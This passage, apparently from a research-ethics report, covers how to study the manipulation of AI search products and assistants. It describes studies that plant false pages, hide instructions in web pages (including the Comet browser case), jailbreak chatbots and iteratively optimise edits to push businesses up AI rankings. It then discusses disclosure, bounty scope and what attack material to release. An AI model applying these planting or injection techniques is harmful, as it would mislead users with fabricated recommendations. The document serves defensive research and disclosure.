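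Invented names have a less obvious drawback. A model that rejects every unfamiliar name would do well in a test that used only invented brands, but the test would show little about how it handles false praise for a famous one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended a planted product in the main test. In a smaller test with clean search results, however, it also rejected OpenClaw, a real open-source assistant, or its add-ons in eight of ten cases. It did not do this in three tests of a similar product or eight tests of other developer tools, so the reaction may be peculiar to OpenClaw.

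Banning instructions to the model seems to restrict research less. Chen and colleagues tested text hidden from people viewing the page. On Gemini 3 Flash, hidden instructions succeeded in one of 44 cases, whereas hidden text that imitated evidence succeeded in eight. Across all 13 models, the instructions worked only 0.3 per cent of the time. A team studying how models weigh evidence can therefore leave instructions out, and should do so on the live web, where a stranger's AI agent might follow them.

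A volume limit has to cover harmless posts too. Liu and colleagues at Fudan University needed only 27 articles for their first citation test, but they also planned to check how easily new accounts could publish, which allowed for up to 1,320 harmless posts. Posting limits and failed registrations kept the actual number lower.

Where to plant false content and how long to leave it up depend partly on the site. A preprint server gives each paper a permanent identifier and makes it available for other researchers to cite, so it is one of the worst places for temporary false content. But deleting the content too soon can spoil the test. ChatGPT took three to five days to start citing the Fudan team's invented fuel-tank concept, so it would have looked resistant if the team had deleted the articles after two days.

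### Two policies for two settings

Liu and colleagues published on the live web and excluded five areas from all their experiments: health and medical advice, financial guidance, politics and elections, public safety, and content aimed at vulnerable groups such as children or patients. They allowed low-risk technical, academic, consumer, lifestyle and travel topics. They also ruled out impersonating real people and organisations, and kept calls to action out of their articles on whether AI will replace junior programmers.

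Chen and colleagues took three of their four subjects from health, finance and law, areas that a cautious team working on the live web would avoid. They kept every planted page inside the sandbox, promoted only invented brands, and did not allow the generator to impersonate real institutions. They required background facts to be true and confined the falsehood to the claim about the promoted product or service.

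The difference in setting justifies most of the difference in subject. The harm a false text does depends on how many people see it, how many believe it and how badly the belief affects them. In a sandbox no member of the public sees it, so even dangerous advice injures nobody during the test. On the live web the team can't control how many people read it, so it has to pick a falsehood that would do a believer very little harm. The Fudan rules would have kept bixonimania off the web. Chen and colleagues' rules would have allowed a paper about it in the sandbox, though without the false references to real journals.

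A list of banned subjects can miss harmful content, as the Fudan team's articles show. The team kept visa, safety and medical claims out of its travel articles, as its list required, but still made damaging claims about real destinations. Its articles about programmers also complied with the list, although they posed a risk to readers choosing a career.

A better test would be to ask what a person who believed the text might reasonably do, and whether they could undo it. Someone who tries to buy an invented keyboard wastes a few minutes, while someone who gives up a computing course may not get the place back. This test would have ruled out the articles about programmers, and a ban on damaging claims about real places would have ruled out the travel articles. The list of subjects is still a useful first check because it is quick to apply and hard to dispute.

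Liu and colleagues describe their invented institutions as clearly non-existent, and acknowledge that such labels can still resemble false attributions to real ones. They are right to worry, because an ordinary reader cannot quickly tell an invented research firm from a small real one, particularly in an article that also contains precise statistics. A name is clearly fictional only if the intended reader would recognise it as fictional without looking it up.

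A sandbox doesn't make every text acceptable. Chen and colleagues softened two texts whose wording raised regulatory concerns, one about evading privacy controls and the other guaranteeing financial returns. In a pilot test, the milder versions still worked. Trying the milder version first would be a sensible general rule, since a team often can't tell in advance whether the worst wording works any better.

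### Removing the signs of a fake

The Gothenburg team added signs that its papers were fake, whereas Chen and colleagues removed such signs from theirs. A person checked 528 planted texts for patterns that a language model tends to repeat across documents, such as phrases, author names and clustered publication dates, and varied them.

Cleaning up the generated text makes the measurement more valid. If every fake contains the same odd phrase, a model may reject the fakes because of the phrase. A real fraudster would soon remove such a clue, so the researchers will overestimate how well the model detects fraud. Kumar and Sahaym found the same problem in tests of filters, which did well partly because the planted passages repeated the user's question.

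The cleaned texts are also more useful to a fraudster, and harder for a moderator to recognise if they leak. For example, the generator had sometimes used web addresses on domains reserved for examples, which nobody can register, and the reviewers replaced them with plausible fictional ones. That is reasonable in a sandbox, but anyone could later register one of the plausible addresses and put a real fraudulent site there.

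A team can reduce the conflict by cleaning only as much as its question requires. It could test a sample of texts before and after editing and, if the success rates are about the same, use the unedited, obviously fake texts for the rest of the study. If editing changes the success rate, the team has learned something about the model and can keep the edited texts in the sandbox. On the live web, it is usually better to leave in the signs that a text is fake and accept a less realistic test, but those signs have to be where a hurried reader will see them. A plain statement in the title and opening sentence that the subject is invented would have protected people much better than a joke in the funding section. It would also have changed the experiment, because an AI search product might have repeated the warning, but whether products do that is also worth measuring.

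### When a language model writes the text

ChatGPT drafted the Fudan team's articles, and the researchers edited them by hand. In their paper, Liu and colleagues accept responsibility for the study's design, data, analysis and reported claims. Researchers should accept the same responsibility for every sentence they publish as part of a test, including those they did not write, because they chose the task and decided to post the result. The company that supplies the model may share the blame if the model produces text despite obvious danger, but the company can't know where the text will be published.

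This kind of responsibility requires someone to read the output. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-5.4-mini for fictional brands, but in 14 of the 44 tasks the brand had the same name as a real product. They replaced those names after a later check. A team that published such texts unread would have unintentionally spread false claims about real companies.

A team should also post generated text on the live web only if it can read all of it, which limits how much it can publish. If one text in 100 contains a serious mistake of this kind, the chance that at least one of 100 unread texts contains it is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent.

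Model providers restrict deceptive writing, but their rules differ. Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, revised in December 2024, bars several kinds of content intended to deceive, including misleading claims of expertise in health, finance or law. It allows exceptions for educational or scientific reasons. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 bars misinformation and fake reviews, though the company said it would continue to support security work such as finding vulnerabilities with the system owner's consent. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 bars fraud, scams, spam and impersonation.

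An exception for testing with the owner's consent suits a team that attacks its own copy of a search system. It helps a team much less if they test another company's product without asking, even if the test is ethically sound. Providers often revise their rules, so a team should keep a dated copy of the version it relied on and get a written answer from the provider if the rules are unclear.

Refusals can bias a study in ways that the success rate does not show. Suppose a team asks a model for 100 texts about household goods and 100 about food supplements, and the model writes all the household texts but only 40 of the supplement texts. If half the texts in each group succeed, there are 70 successes, which is 50 per cent of the texts written but only 35 per cent of those requested. The first percentage measures how well the texts work, and the second measures what somebody could achieve with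 that model alone. A paper should report both and count the refusals separately for each subject. Neither figure is an upper limit on the threat, because real attackers are not confined to one provider's model.

A model can also comply only in part. GPT-5.4-mini sometimes weakened the false claim by adding regulatory boilerplate or mentioning alternatives, and Chen and colleagues removed these additions where they undermined the attack. Their success rates therefore measure the model's output after careful human editing, not the output of the model alone.

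A refusal is a good moment to reconsider the request. The team may be able to answer its question with a less sensitive subject, with test material that other researchers have published, or with an agreement from the provider. The team should not lie about the work to get the text, as the University of Zurich team did when it told its model that Reddit users had consented.

Some providers have programmes for outside researchers, although these were not designed mainly for studying search manipulation. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program and Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program give approved applicants credit to use the companies' models, but not permission to break the usage rules. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, launched in February 2026, gives verified users fuller help with defensive security work. It mainly covers software flaws and intrusions, so a team that needs to generate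 false product pages should first ask whether its project qualifies.

### Cleaning up

Cleanup is easiest if the team prepares for it before publishing anything. In the Fudan study, the made-up names and figures in each article served as markers of the team's own text. To make sure that an invented topic was new, Liu and colleagues first asked all ten platforms about it and calculated

PKD = (number of platforms that already gave a substantive answer) ÷ 10.

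A topic qualified only if its prior knowledge density (PKD) was below 0.05. With ten platforms, only a value of zero meets that limit, so a single substantive answer ruled a topic out. For real topics, the same test applied to the markers.

Markers need different handling during cleanup than during measurement. When the researchers could not agree whether an answer contained a paraphrase of a marker, they counted the marker as absent, which avoids exaggerating the attack's success rate. Someone looking for leftover falsehoods should instead treat a doubtful case as a copy until they have checked it.

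For each post it controlled, the Fudan team logged the site, address, publication time, removal steps and whether anyone could still reach or edit the post. Its rule was to delete these posts within four weeks of the end of each phase of the experiment. If a post remained editable, the team added a visible notice that it was research content. The team also watched for people resharing the material or writing new posts based on it, and later asked all ten platforms about the topics again.

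The procedure is thorough, but the deadline is generous. Because the four weeks start at the end of a phase, a post can stay online for much longer than four weeks, and it has no scientific use after the last planned measurement. In the main experiment, the team deleted the articles on day 11, earlier than its rule required. A stricter rule would require deletion on the day of the final measurement, with saved copies and screenshots as evidence.

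It was important to check every platform again, including those that had not cited the text before. Before the deletion, Qwen was the main platform citing the article about the invented keyboard. Afterwards, the citations came from Yuanbao and Doubao. A team that rechecked only Qwen would have concluded too early that the article was gone.

A few clean answers are weak evidence that a platform has stopped using the text. If it still used the text in 10 per cent of its answers, 30 independent queries would have a 4 per cent chance of all returning clean answers, so 30 clean answers are roughly enough to rule out a rate that high. Ruling out 1 per cent takes about 300. Chen, Canini and colleagues found that some AI search services answer one customer from a copy of a page they fetched for another, so while a false page is still online, the researchers' own queries may help to put it in front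 of strangers. It is therefore safer to leave the long series of checks until the page is offline.

Before deleting an article about an invented subject, a team may do better to replace it with a short statement that the subject was invented for a study. The team's own text is often the only material about the subject on the web, so a search product that fetches the page again will find the correction instead of nothing. The team can delete the statement once the old claims have stopped appearing. Several AI systems began to give corrected answers after the publicity about bixonimania, which suggests that this approach can work. However, the coverage in *Nature* was far more prominent than a research team's notice would be.

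Researchers cannot reliably clean up posts when someone else controls the accounts. Liu and colleagues paid a vendor to publish some of their posts, so they could only send deletion requests to the vendor's service and to the publishing sites where they could find a contact, and record which pages were still accessible. They could have made removal by a fixed date a condition of the purchase, but a business that sells posts through accounts with unrelated histories may not keep its word.

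## Reporting the weakness to those who can reduce it

After the researchers delete their test pages, the search product is still as easy to manipulate as before. What they learned could help its operator protect people or help a fraudster deceive them. Researchers usually handle such knowledge through coordinated disclosure, also called responsible disclosure, in which they report the weakness privately to those who can reduce it, give them time to act, and then publish.

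### The usual procedure and its deadlines

A researcher who finds an ordinary software flaw confirms that it is real, then reports it to the company with enough evidence for its engineers to reproduce it. The researcher and the company agree on a publication date, and the researcher tests the fix before both publish. The main international standard, ISO/IEC 29147, covers how companies should receive such reports and inform their users, but it doesn't set a single deadline for everyone.

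The best-known deadlines come from organisations that handle many reports. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports between researchers and companies, normally publishes 45 days after the initial report, even if no fix exists. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives companies 90 days to fix a flaw. If the fix arrives in time, it allows 30 more days for users to install it. If attackers are already using the flaw, the company has seven days to fix it.

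*Ethics and Etiquette*, the 2026 guidelines of the security conference Financial Cryptography and Data Security, recommends telling companies about a weakness 45 to 90 days before publication. Researchers may submit a paper before telling anyone, as long as it explains how they plan to do so. USENIX's stricter 2025 guidelines expect researchers to report a weakness as soon as they discover it. Reviewers may reject a paper if the researchers neither reported the weakness before submitting nor gave convincing reasons for waiting.

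The two policies can differ by months. Suppose a team finds a weakness in January, submits a paper in February and publishes it on 15 August. Under the USENIX policy the company should hear in January, while under the other it could hear as late as 1 July. The USENIX policy protects users better, because somebody else may find the weakness in the meantime. A team can usually confirm a search attack by repeating it, so the chance that reviewers might find a mistake is seldom a good reason to delay alarming the company.

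### Why a complete fix may not exist

Some weaknesses in search do suit this procedure. In *Boosting Big Brother* (2023), Boucher, Pajola and colleagues attacked search engines with words that look normal on screen but contain look-alike letters or invisible characters. Someone who copies such a word from a social media post into a search box may see mainly the attacker's pages, because hardly any other page contains that exact string. The researchers tested Google and Bing by hosting an altered copy of a small edition of Wikipedia.

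Google had evidently dealt with two of the invisible characters already, since it found pages containing them almost as easily as unaltered ones. Pages with a third disappeared from ordinary results. An engineer can therefore remove the invisible characters, convert look-alike letters to common ones, and run the same searches again to check the fix. Boucher and colleagues notified both search engines before publishing, but do not mention a reply.

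An engineer has nothing so obvious to remove when a page makes a false claim in ordinary words. When Caville and colleagues edited pages about hotels and tours, one of the Claude models sometimes noticed instructions planted in a page and named the page responsible. A search product could turn that into a warning. But the models did not consistently notice plain false claims, which resemble the rest of the web. The researchers suggest giving less weight to a ranking that only one page asserts, though they did not test this. Doing so might also penalise a good new restaurant that only one critic has visited.

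A fix that blocks one wording of an attack may not block the next. In one attack that Caville and colleagues describe, three successive versions of an edit moved a tour business to second place, then off the list, then to first place. Results also vary between models. For one query, edits developed on Claude Haiku 4.5 put the business first in every repeat on that model, but in only 17.5 per cent of repeats on Claude Sonnet 5. Edits developed on Sonnet worked every time on Haiku. A company that checked a report only on Sonnet could wrongly conclude that its customers were safe.

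Several companies usually share the weakness, and each can reduce only part of it. Liu and colleagues suggest that AI search platforms limit how much of an answer comes from any one website. They did not test this limit, and they acknowledge that it could make answers worse on narrow subjects with only a few good sources.

Ninety days is long enough for a company to reproduce the result, strip out text that a page hides from its visitors, watch the affected subjects for abuse, and decide which department is responsible, though not to stop language models from relying on persuasive text. The team can request progress by set dates, such as a named contact within two weeks, the company's own measurement by day 45, and a statement by day 90 of what has changed and what remains unresolved. The deadline also means that publication doesn't have to wait indefinitely for a complete fix.

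### Is a known technique worth reporting?

Before contacting anyone, a team must decide whether its findings are worth reporting. Owiredu-Ashley (2026) decided that those in *ADVERSA* were not. The study tested chatbots, not search products. A language model trained to attack made up to ten attempts per conversation to get Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.2 to produce harmful material, such as a phishing email imitating a bank. It succeeded in four of 15 conversations, three times on the first attempt.

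Owiredu-Ashley notified no company before publication "because no novel technical vulnerability was identified". The successful prompts presented the request as legitimate work, such as academic research, an approach earlier papers had already described. Search researchers could easily give the same reason, because specialists have known for years that AI search can repeat false claims from web pages.

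This argument has some merit. A company that receives a hundred reports of the same trick has less time for new problems. The evidence was also thin, with only one conversation for each combination of task and model, and Owiredu-Ashley warns against treating the results as stable properties of any model.

Still, the argument does not meet USENIX's standard, which applies to papers submitted there but is a useful test for others. USENIX wants researchers who delay a report to explain why the delay is better for users or the public, and the age of a technique does not explain that. A company may know that a technique exists without knowing that it still works on the company's current model, on which subjects it works, or how often.

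Owiredu-Ashley also withheld the exact prompts because they could help attackers. If the wording would help attackers in ways that earlier papers don't, it would also help the companies' engineers. The report would have consisted of four transcripts, two for Anthropic and one each for Google and OpenAI, and would perhaps have taken an afternoon to prepare.

The rules of Financial Cryptography and Data Security use novelty more sensibly, to help determine how long researchers should wait. A company that wants more than 90 days might, for example, provide convincing evidence that the weakness was previously unknown and that it needs the time to protect everyone. By the same logic, a familiar weakness justifies a shorter wait, but researchers should still report it to the company. A team can reasonably skip the report if the operator has already acknowledged the same failure in the same version,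 or if the result concerns a laboratory system that nobody else uses.

### Who should receive the report

Researchers can often tell from the experiment who can reduce the weakness. If a model treats a false page as true when they give it the page directly, they should tell the model's developer. If a poor page ranks highly, they should also tell the search provider. If paid posts stay online for weeks, they should tell the publishing platform too.

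Liu and colleagues reported their methods, findings and suggested defences to all ten AI search platforms in their study. The disclosure they describe did not include the publishing platforms, although they argue that these companies control half of the problem. A publishing platform checks a post against its own rules, and an AI search product later presents the same post as evidence.

The publishing platforms could also see signs of a campaign that a search company can't. When a vendor like the one Liu and colleagues paid reuses old accounts, moderators could look for accounts that suddenly change subject, or for near-identical posts that appear on several sites within minutes. The researchers asked the sites to delete the vendor's posts, but telling them how the vendor worked would probably have been more useful.

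In an earlier study from the same university, *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation* (2026), Chen, Hong and colleagues collected 1,602 spam websites that were already online and reported all of them to Google. They separately prepared reports on weaknesses in nine AI search products for the developers, with steps to reproduce the attacks and suggestions for reducing them.

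They were less careful about timing. The paper, released in March 2026, says they "have contacted or are contacting" the developers, so some developers may have heard about the attacks no earlier than the public did, which would defeat the purpose of private reporting.

Caville and colleagues tested only Claude and reported the weakness only to Anthropic. The weakness is probably not unique to Claude, so a short notice to other companies would have been worthwhile, provided it made clear that the researchers had not tested those companies' products. When many companies are involved, a team should contact them all on the same day and set one publication date. Otherwise the first company to announce a fix may reveal the method to people who want to use it on the others. The slowest company shouldn't hold up the others. A coordinating body can help if the team lacks the contacts or the time.

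### Bounty programmes and manipulated answers

The obvious place to send a report is often a bug-bounty programme, but its rules may exclude manipulated answers. According to SecurityWeek, Google's dedicated AI programme, announced in October 2025, does not cover three kinds of problem:

- prompt injections, meaning instructions planted in text that a model reads
- jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safety rules
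- alignment issues, where a model behaves differently from what its developers intended

Google does not think a reward programme suits content problems, and asks people to report them through the product, with details of the model and the context. The programme does cover attacks that change a victim's account, leak private information or persistently manipulate a victim's AI environment. A planted page that alters one hotel ranking would most likely count as a content problem. A page that changed what an assistant remembered about a user, and so affected later conversations, would have a better chance of qualifying.

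Under the March 2025 version of its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, Google treats many risks of abuse as inherent in a product's features, so it can reduce them but not fix them like a bug. It pays nothing for issues it already knows about, or for harmful uses of an AI product that other tools already make possible. Researchers still have a duty to report a weakness when Google won't pay for the report.

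OpenAI took a similar view when it opened its bug bounty programme in April 2023. It excluded problems with the content of a model's output, reasoning that they are not separate bugs that engineers can fix directly, and provided another form for reporting them. Chen, Hong and colleagues nevertheless list the programme among their reporting channels.

Anthropic has also used separate channels for reports of software flaws and reports of harmful answers. Its bounties for model behaviour have concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards on many dangerous questions, so a false restaurant ranking would not qualify. Microsoft's Copilot programme has covered manipulated responses that affect another user's security, but not answers that are merely inaccurate. Perplexity accepts security reports and acknowledged the one from Liu and colleagues, which did not involve a conventional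 software flaw.

Whichever channel a team chooses, its report should explain what an outsider can do to other people. "The answer was wrong" sounds like a complaint about quality, so the team should describe the security problem instead, for example by writing "Anyone with a free account on this forum can change what your customers read about this medicine", if that is true. A security contact is better than a feedback button because the team can agree on a disclosure date with the contact. If the button is the only official route, the team should use it and also write to a named person.

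### Proposals for shared flaw reports

In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre, Klyman and colleagues argue that general-purpose AI needs its own system for reporting flaws. They propose a standard form for details such as the system involved, what went wrong and how to reproduce it. They want companies to accept a much wider range of flaws than most bounty programmes do. They also propose shared infrastructure to send each report to everyone it may concern, because a flaw in one company's model often exists in others.

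A shared reporting channel would suit search manipulation well. A team would no longer have to persuade a security department that a false recommendation is a bug, and it could reach the model maker, the search provider and the forum with one document. But the channel would also send working attacks to many more people, any of whom might leak them. A sensible compromise would be to send everyone a description and give the attack texts only to organisations that need them for testing.

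Researchers also need protection while they report. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked companies to promise not to sue good-faith researchers or close their accounts. For search tests, the promise to keep accounts open may matter more, because a researcher without an account can't check whether the fix works.

### Sending evidence and checking the fix

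A screenshot of one bad answer is weak evidence, because these products give different answers to the same question. If an attack works three times in ten, an engineer who tries it twice has a 49 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. With ten tries the chance falls to about 3 per cent. The report should include the number of attempts and failures, and the answers the product gave before the manipulation. The engineer also needs the exact questions, the date, the language, the product version and saved copies of the pages.

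After the company announces a fix, the team should repeat the test, because the fix may be incomplete. *Agentic Browser Security* (2025), by Chaikin and Sahib of Brave, which makes a rival browser, showed that Perplexity's Comet browser followed instructions hidden in a web page when a user asked for a summary. Brave reported this to Perplexity on 25 July 2025, and Perplexity had a first fix within two days. A test the next day showed that the fix was incomplete. By 13 August the problem appeared to be solved, and Brave published on 20 August. Further tests after publication showed that the attack was still partly possible.

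Brave had a commercial interest in the result, but the case is instructive because Perplexity responded quickly and because planted instructions are easier to stop than persuasive falsehoods.

A retest should also record whether the product searched and whether it retrieved the planted page, because an attack can fail for reasons unrelated to the fix. When Chen, Hong and colleagues tested AI search products with queries that had led to spam pages on Google, ChatGPT did not search the web for 75.8 per cent of them. In about seven out of ten of those cases, it had apparently treated the query as a statement that needed no search.

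The team also needs to find out whether the company has fixed the weakness or only blocked the examples it received. Suppose the team has 40 manipulated texts that work. It could send 20 with the first report, tell the company it has 20 more, and hand those over after the retest. If the fix stops all of the first 20 but only six of the others, the company has mostly blocked particular wordings. Holding texts back deprives engineers of examples they could use to build a better fix. If people are already being harmed, the team should send everything at once and write new texts for the retest.

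### What companies did with the reports

| Study | Who received a report | Response the researchers describe |
|---|---|---|
| Boucher and colleagues | Two search engines | None |
| Nestaas and colleagues | Affected companies, in March 2024 | Microsoft acknowledged the issues and added protections |
| Chen, Hong and colleagues | Google, about spam sites; developers of nine products, some perhaps after release | None |
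| Liu and colleagues | All ten AI search platforms | Six acknowledged the report |
| Caville and colleagues | Anthropic | None |
| Owiredu-Ashley | Nobody | Not applicable |

The researchers describe a change to a product in only one of these cases. Nestaas and colleagues at ETH Zurich reported their camera experiment and related attacks in March 2024 and released the paper that June, so the companies had roughly the customary 90 days before publication. Microsoft's response shows that a private report can lead to a change even when the weakness can't be fully fixed. It is harder to judge how much the new protections helped, because a new filter may do little to stop an attacker who rewrites the page.

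Doubao, Qwen, Kimi, ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI search acknowledged the Fudan report. They indicated that they would consider the findings "an important reference for future product optimization", a polite reply that doesn't commit them to anything. Liu and colleagues mention no acknowledgement from the other four platforms (Grok, DeepSeek, Wenxin and Yuanbao) and describe no resulting fix at any of the ten.

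The responses may have differed because the attacks were different. The ETH Zurich team relied mainly on instructions addressed to the model, which Microsoft could try to detect and ignore. The Fudan team posted ordinary articles with invented facts, and nobody has a reliable filter for those. Two cases are too few to establish this, and Microsoft may have been more diligent. But a team that reports persuasive text should expect a slower and vaguer answer than one that reports hidden instructions.

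Researchers could make such comparisons much easier by publishing the date of each report, the date and substance of each reply, and the attack's success rate before and after any change. Readers could then tell whether a company ignored a warning or tried to fix the weakness and failed.

### When the company does not cooperate

A company's failure to reply is the easiest failure to deal with. The report may have gone to an unread inbox, so the team should try a second channel after a week or two and then ask a coordinating body to make contact. If that fails too, the team can publish on the date it gave at the start, because a company that never replies shouldn't get more time than one that does.

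The team should look closely at a denial, because the company may be right. Its engineers may have found that the result depends on an unusual setting, or that the product would have recommended the hotel without the attack. The team should offer more trials and, if possible, repeat the attack while an engineer watches. Sometimes the company accepts the facts but regards trusting web pages as normal behaviour. The team should then publish the company's explanation next to its own, since users are entitled to know that the company doesn't plan to change anything.

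If a company asks for silence because it is testing a filter and needs three more weeks, the team can check that reason, and agreeing usually does the public little harm. But a request to say nothing until the company has solved the problem could keep the team silent for years. Bounty programmes can create the same difficulty less openly, because some forbid participants to publish without permission. A team should read those terms before it submits anything, and turn down the money if taking it would let the company block publication.

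Researchers normally wait less time before publishing a weakness that is already being exploited, as with Project Zero's seven-day deadline. For search manipulation, a better trigger for shortening the wait is evidence that people are using the particular method the team discovered, or that a specific deception is hurting people now. If exploitation of the general weakness were enough, there would be no wait at all, because GEO vendors already sell ways to exploit it. If an AI search product is giving out a fraudster's phone number as a bank's helpline, the team should warn the bank, the search company and the public the same day, without explaining how the number got there.

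### Publishing early or waiting

Early publication is easier to justify for search manipulation than for most software flaws. There may be no complete fix to wait for, and users can act on a warning, for example by checking a recommendation against a source they already trust. Many manipulators already know the general methods, so secrecy mainly keeps the public uninformed. Publication also alerts other companies with the same weakness sooner, and the publicity may persuade a reluctant company to assign engineers to the problem.

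Waiting to publish has advantages too. A company can often block the easiest attacks within weeks, and a detailed paper released before then helps people who would never have worked out the method themselves. An early warning also doesn't protect everyone, because most users of a search product will never read the paper or the news coverage, and someone with an urgent medical question may have no trusted source to check the answer against.

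Researchers can resolve much of this conflict by publishing the warning separately from the method. In 2025 Project Zero began a trial of this approach. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it announces the affected company and product and the date the deadline expires, but it withholds technical details until later. For most software this helps attackers very little, because they still have to find the flaw.

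A warning about search manipulation can reveal much of the method. A dishonest seller who read that a particular product relies on new forum posts about food supplements would know where to post and what to write about. An early warning should therefore be less specific than Project Zero's. The team could advise people not to rely on AI search alone when choosing supplements, then name the product and the forum after the company has had its 90 days.

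## Deciding which methods, code and texts to publish

Once the company has had its 90 days, the team can name the product, but it still has to decide how much of the attack to publish along with the warning. A study of search manipulation usually produces several things that a team can publish or hold back separately: the finding that a system is weak, the overall numbers, a description of the method, the texts that worked, the generator that wrote them, and knowledge of where to place such texts so that search products find them. A team can release withheld material later, but it can't reliably withdraw what it has published, because other people may already have copied it.

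### What each part is worth to attackers and defenders

The danger of publishing something depends on its marginal uplift, which is how much it helps attackers beyond what is already available. A trick that every spammer knows has almost no marginal uplift, however much harm it does. The team has to weigh the uplift against the value to defenders and to researchers who repeat the study to check it.

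| Part | What it adds for an attacker | What it gives defenders and replicators |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Little, if others have reported similar weaknesses | A reason to act |
| Overall numbers | A guide to the weakest targets | Priorities, and a baseline for measuring improvement |
| Method | Less trial and error | A way to judge whether the result is sound |
| Attack texts | Ready-made examples | Test material for filters |
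| Generator code | New texts on any subject, with little skill | Fresh tests whenever a product changes |
| Placement know-how | A route to real readers | Much for the companies that run the sites and search products, little for anyone else |

A team that withholds its attack texts but publishes the program that wrote them protects very little. Anyone can copy and paste the texts, but they can stop working when the model changes. The edits that Caville and colleagues developed on Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, usually failed on Claude Sonnet 5. A fraudster who had the program could run it again on the new model.

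A team should nearly always publish its overall numbers, but these can show manipulators where to place content. Liu and colleagues compared sites that AI search often cites with sites that it rarely cites. On the rarely cited sites, even the best result took 20 posts to have any visible effect on an AI answer, while a single article on an often-cited site was enough. The paper names the sites, so a manipulator can learn which ones aren't worth the effort. Describing the sites publicly by type and naming them only to the search companies would have given manipulators less help. It would also have stopped outsiders from checking whether a particular search product still relies on a particular site, so the choice is a close one.

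### What manipulators already have

Researchers can judge uplift only against what manipulators can do without the research. Some of the best evidence comes from *GEOHUNTER* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which mapped a commercial GEO network in China across three publishing platforms. The researchers ordered two articles about an invented company from a vendor and noted which accounts published them. They then searched for the other clients those accounts promoted, found more accounts, and kept the ones that showed signs of coordination, such as posting about the same client within a day of at least two other accounts.

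They analysed 1,985 accounts, which had published 466,357 articles that looked like paid promotion. They could be certain of payment only for the two articles they had ordered. In a sample checked by hand, about 92 per cent of the accounts their rule accepted belonged to the network.

They also put shoppers' questions to nine AI assistants. Of the 1,580 cited pages they could retrieve, 4.5 per cent came directly from the network's accounts. Counting every page that names the relevant client raises the share to 20 per cent, but some of those pages are genuine coverage.

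A program that only writes more promotional articles would help this vendor little, because its network doesn't seem to be short of them. Its writers reuse the same titles, and one title pattern for a top-ten list of anti-wrinkle products appears 751 times across 215 accounts. The network grew mainly by adding accounts. In the main group on Bilibili, the best-documented platform, the number of active accounts rose from 349 to 850 between 2024 and 2025, while the number of promotional articles per account rose only from 54 to 62. Tang and colleagues could see only accounts that still existed, so they may have overestimated the growth.

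The vendor may not know which articles work. In a test of 14 clients, the assistants named the client in 52 per cent of answers, but clients with more articles were not named more often. Tang and colleagues couldn't tell why assistants readily named clients in some product categories and hardly ever in others. A generator like the one Caville and colleagues built, which revises each failed edit, would give a vendor feedback on what works. Its marginal uplift is therefore probably larger than that of a tool that simply writes articles, even though both produce the same kind of text.

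Tang and colleagues report nothing that connects the network to published attack research. Some of the articles they collected date from 2019, before AI search existed. Ranked lists grew from 16 per cent of the main Bilibili group's promotional articles in 2024 to 57 per cent in 2025, as Chinese assistants were adding web search. A vendor could have noticed, without reading any research, that assistants favour lists.

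Fraudsters who advertise false support numbers need even less help. During the same search, Tang and colleagues found accounts whose titles mostly advertised fake after-sales hotlines, and excluded them as a separate operation. They did not investigate where those accounts got their methods, but this kind of fraud needs little more than a company's name, a telephone number and a site that search products retrieve from.

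This is only weak evidence that publishing attacks is harmless, because a vendor that copied a technique from a paper would have no reason to say so. The trade does follow research to some extent. Vendors now advertise under the name "generative engine optimization", which Aggarwal and colleagues introduced in an academic paper. A team that releases attack texts could look for copying directly by including an unusual but harmless phrase and searching the web for it a year later. Finding the phrase would prove that someone had reused the text, but not finding it would prove little, since a careful copyist would reword the text.

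### Five release policies

Researchers differ widely on what to publish. Among the studies that share their code at all, *Subverting Fair Image Search with Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (Ghosh, Jagielski and Wilson, 2022) is the most restrictive. Ghosh and colleagues decided to share their code only with research universities and companies whose products might be vulnerable, although an earlier team that attacked the fairness of machine-learning systems had published its code. They built an image search engine designed to show a fair mix of people, then altered photographs in ways that a person can't see but that cause errors in the step meant to make the results fair. The altered photographs gave light-skinned men an unfair advantage in the results while hardly changing how relevant the results were.

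| Study | Public | On request | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Code, questions, scores, cleaned-up model outputs | Attack documents, altered search results, raw logs | Saved web pages, instructions for building link networks |
| Caville and colleagues | Method, overall results, one anonymised example | Nothing offered | Attack program, saved pages, names of businesses, full transcripts |
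| Liu and colleagues | Measurements, list of questions | Nothing offered, though more data may become public | Writing templates and tools that would make misuse easier |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Method and results | Code and data, for approved institutions | Nothing further |
| Kumar and Sahaym | Attack generators, adaptive attacks, every attack passage | Not needed | Trained filter, which anyone can rebuild in 22 minutes |

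Chen and colleagues recognise that both their attack documents and the procedure for making them could help manipulators. Their policy works as long as the public code can run the test but can't generate the documents. The paper explains how each kind of attack is put together and names the language model that wrote the texts, so a competent reader could produce rough versions. The restriction mainly keeps manipulators from getting hundreds of texts that have already been checked and cleaned by hand. This is worthwhile because they would have to repeat that work, while an honest researcher can ask for the finished texts.

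Caville and colleagues held back more, for largely unrelated reasons. The full transcripts contain false claims about real businesses, and the saved pages belong to other people, so a team should withhold both even if they would be useless to an attacker. They also withheld the attack program, although the paper already describes its procedure step by step and the procedure adapts a published method for getting chatbots to break their rules. An engineer who knows the field could probably rebuild it. Withholding it delays capable attackers a little and may stop less capable ones altogether.

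Because of this caution, readers have to take the count of successes on trust. The automatic judge counted 63 trials in which the chosen business came first, and Caville and colleagues rejected one when they checked the answers by hand. They acknowledge that whoever did the checking knew which attack each answer came from. With almost no risk, they could have replaced the names in the transcripts and given the transcripts to one or two outside researchers for a recount.

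Liu and colleagues built two tools that should be treated differently. One drafts posts, adds markers, publishes the posts through each site's own forms and checks AI answers for them. It would be close to a finished product for a GEO vendor, so they are right not to release anything of the kind. The other tool only sends questions to AI search products and records which sites they cite. Companies already sell that service, in one case from $29 a month, so releasing the tool would give manipulators little new and would help auditors who have no budget.

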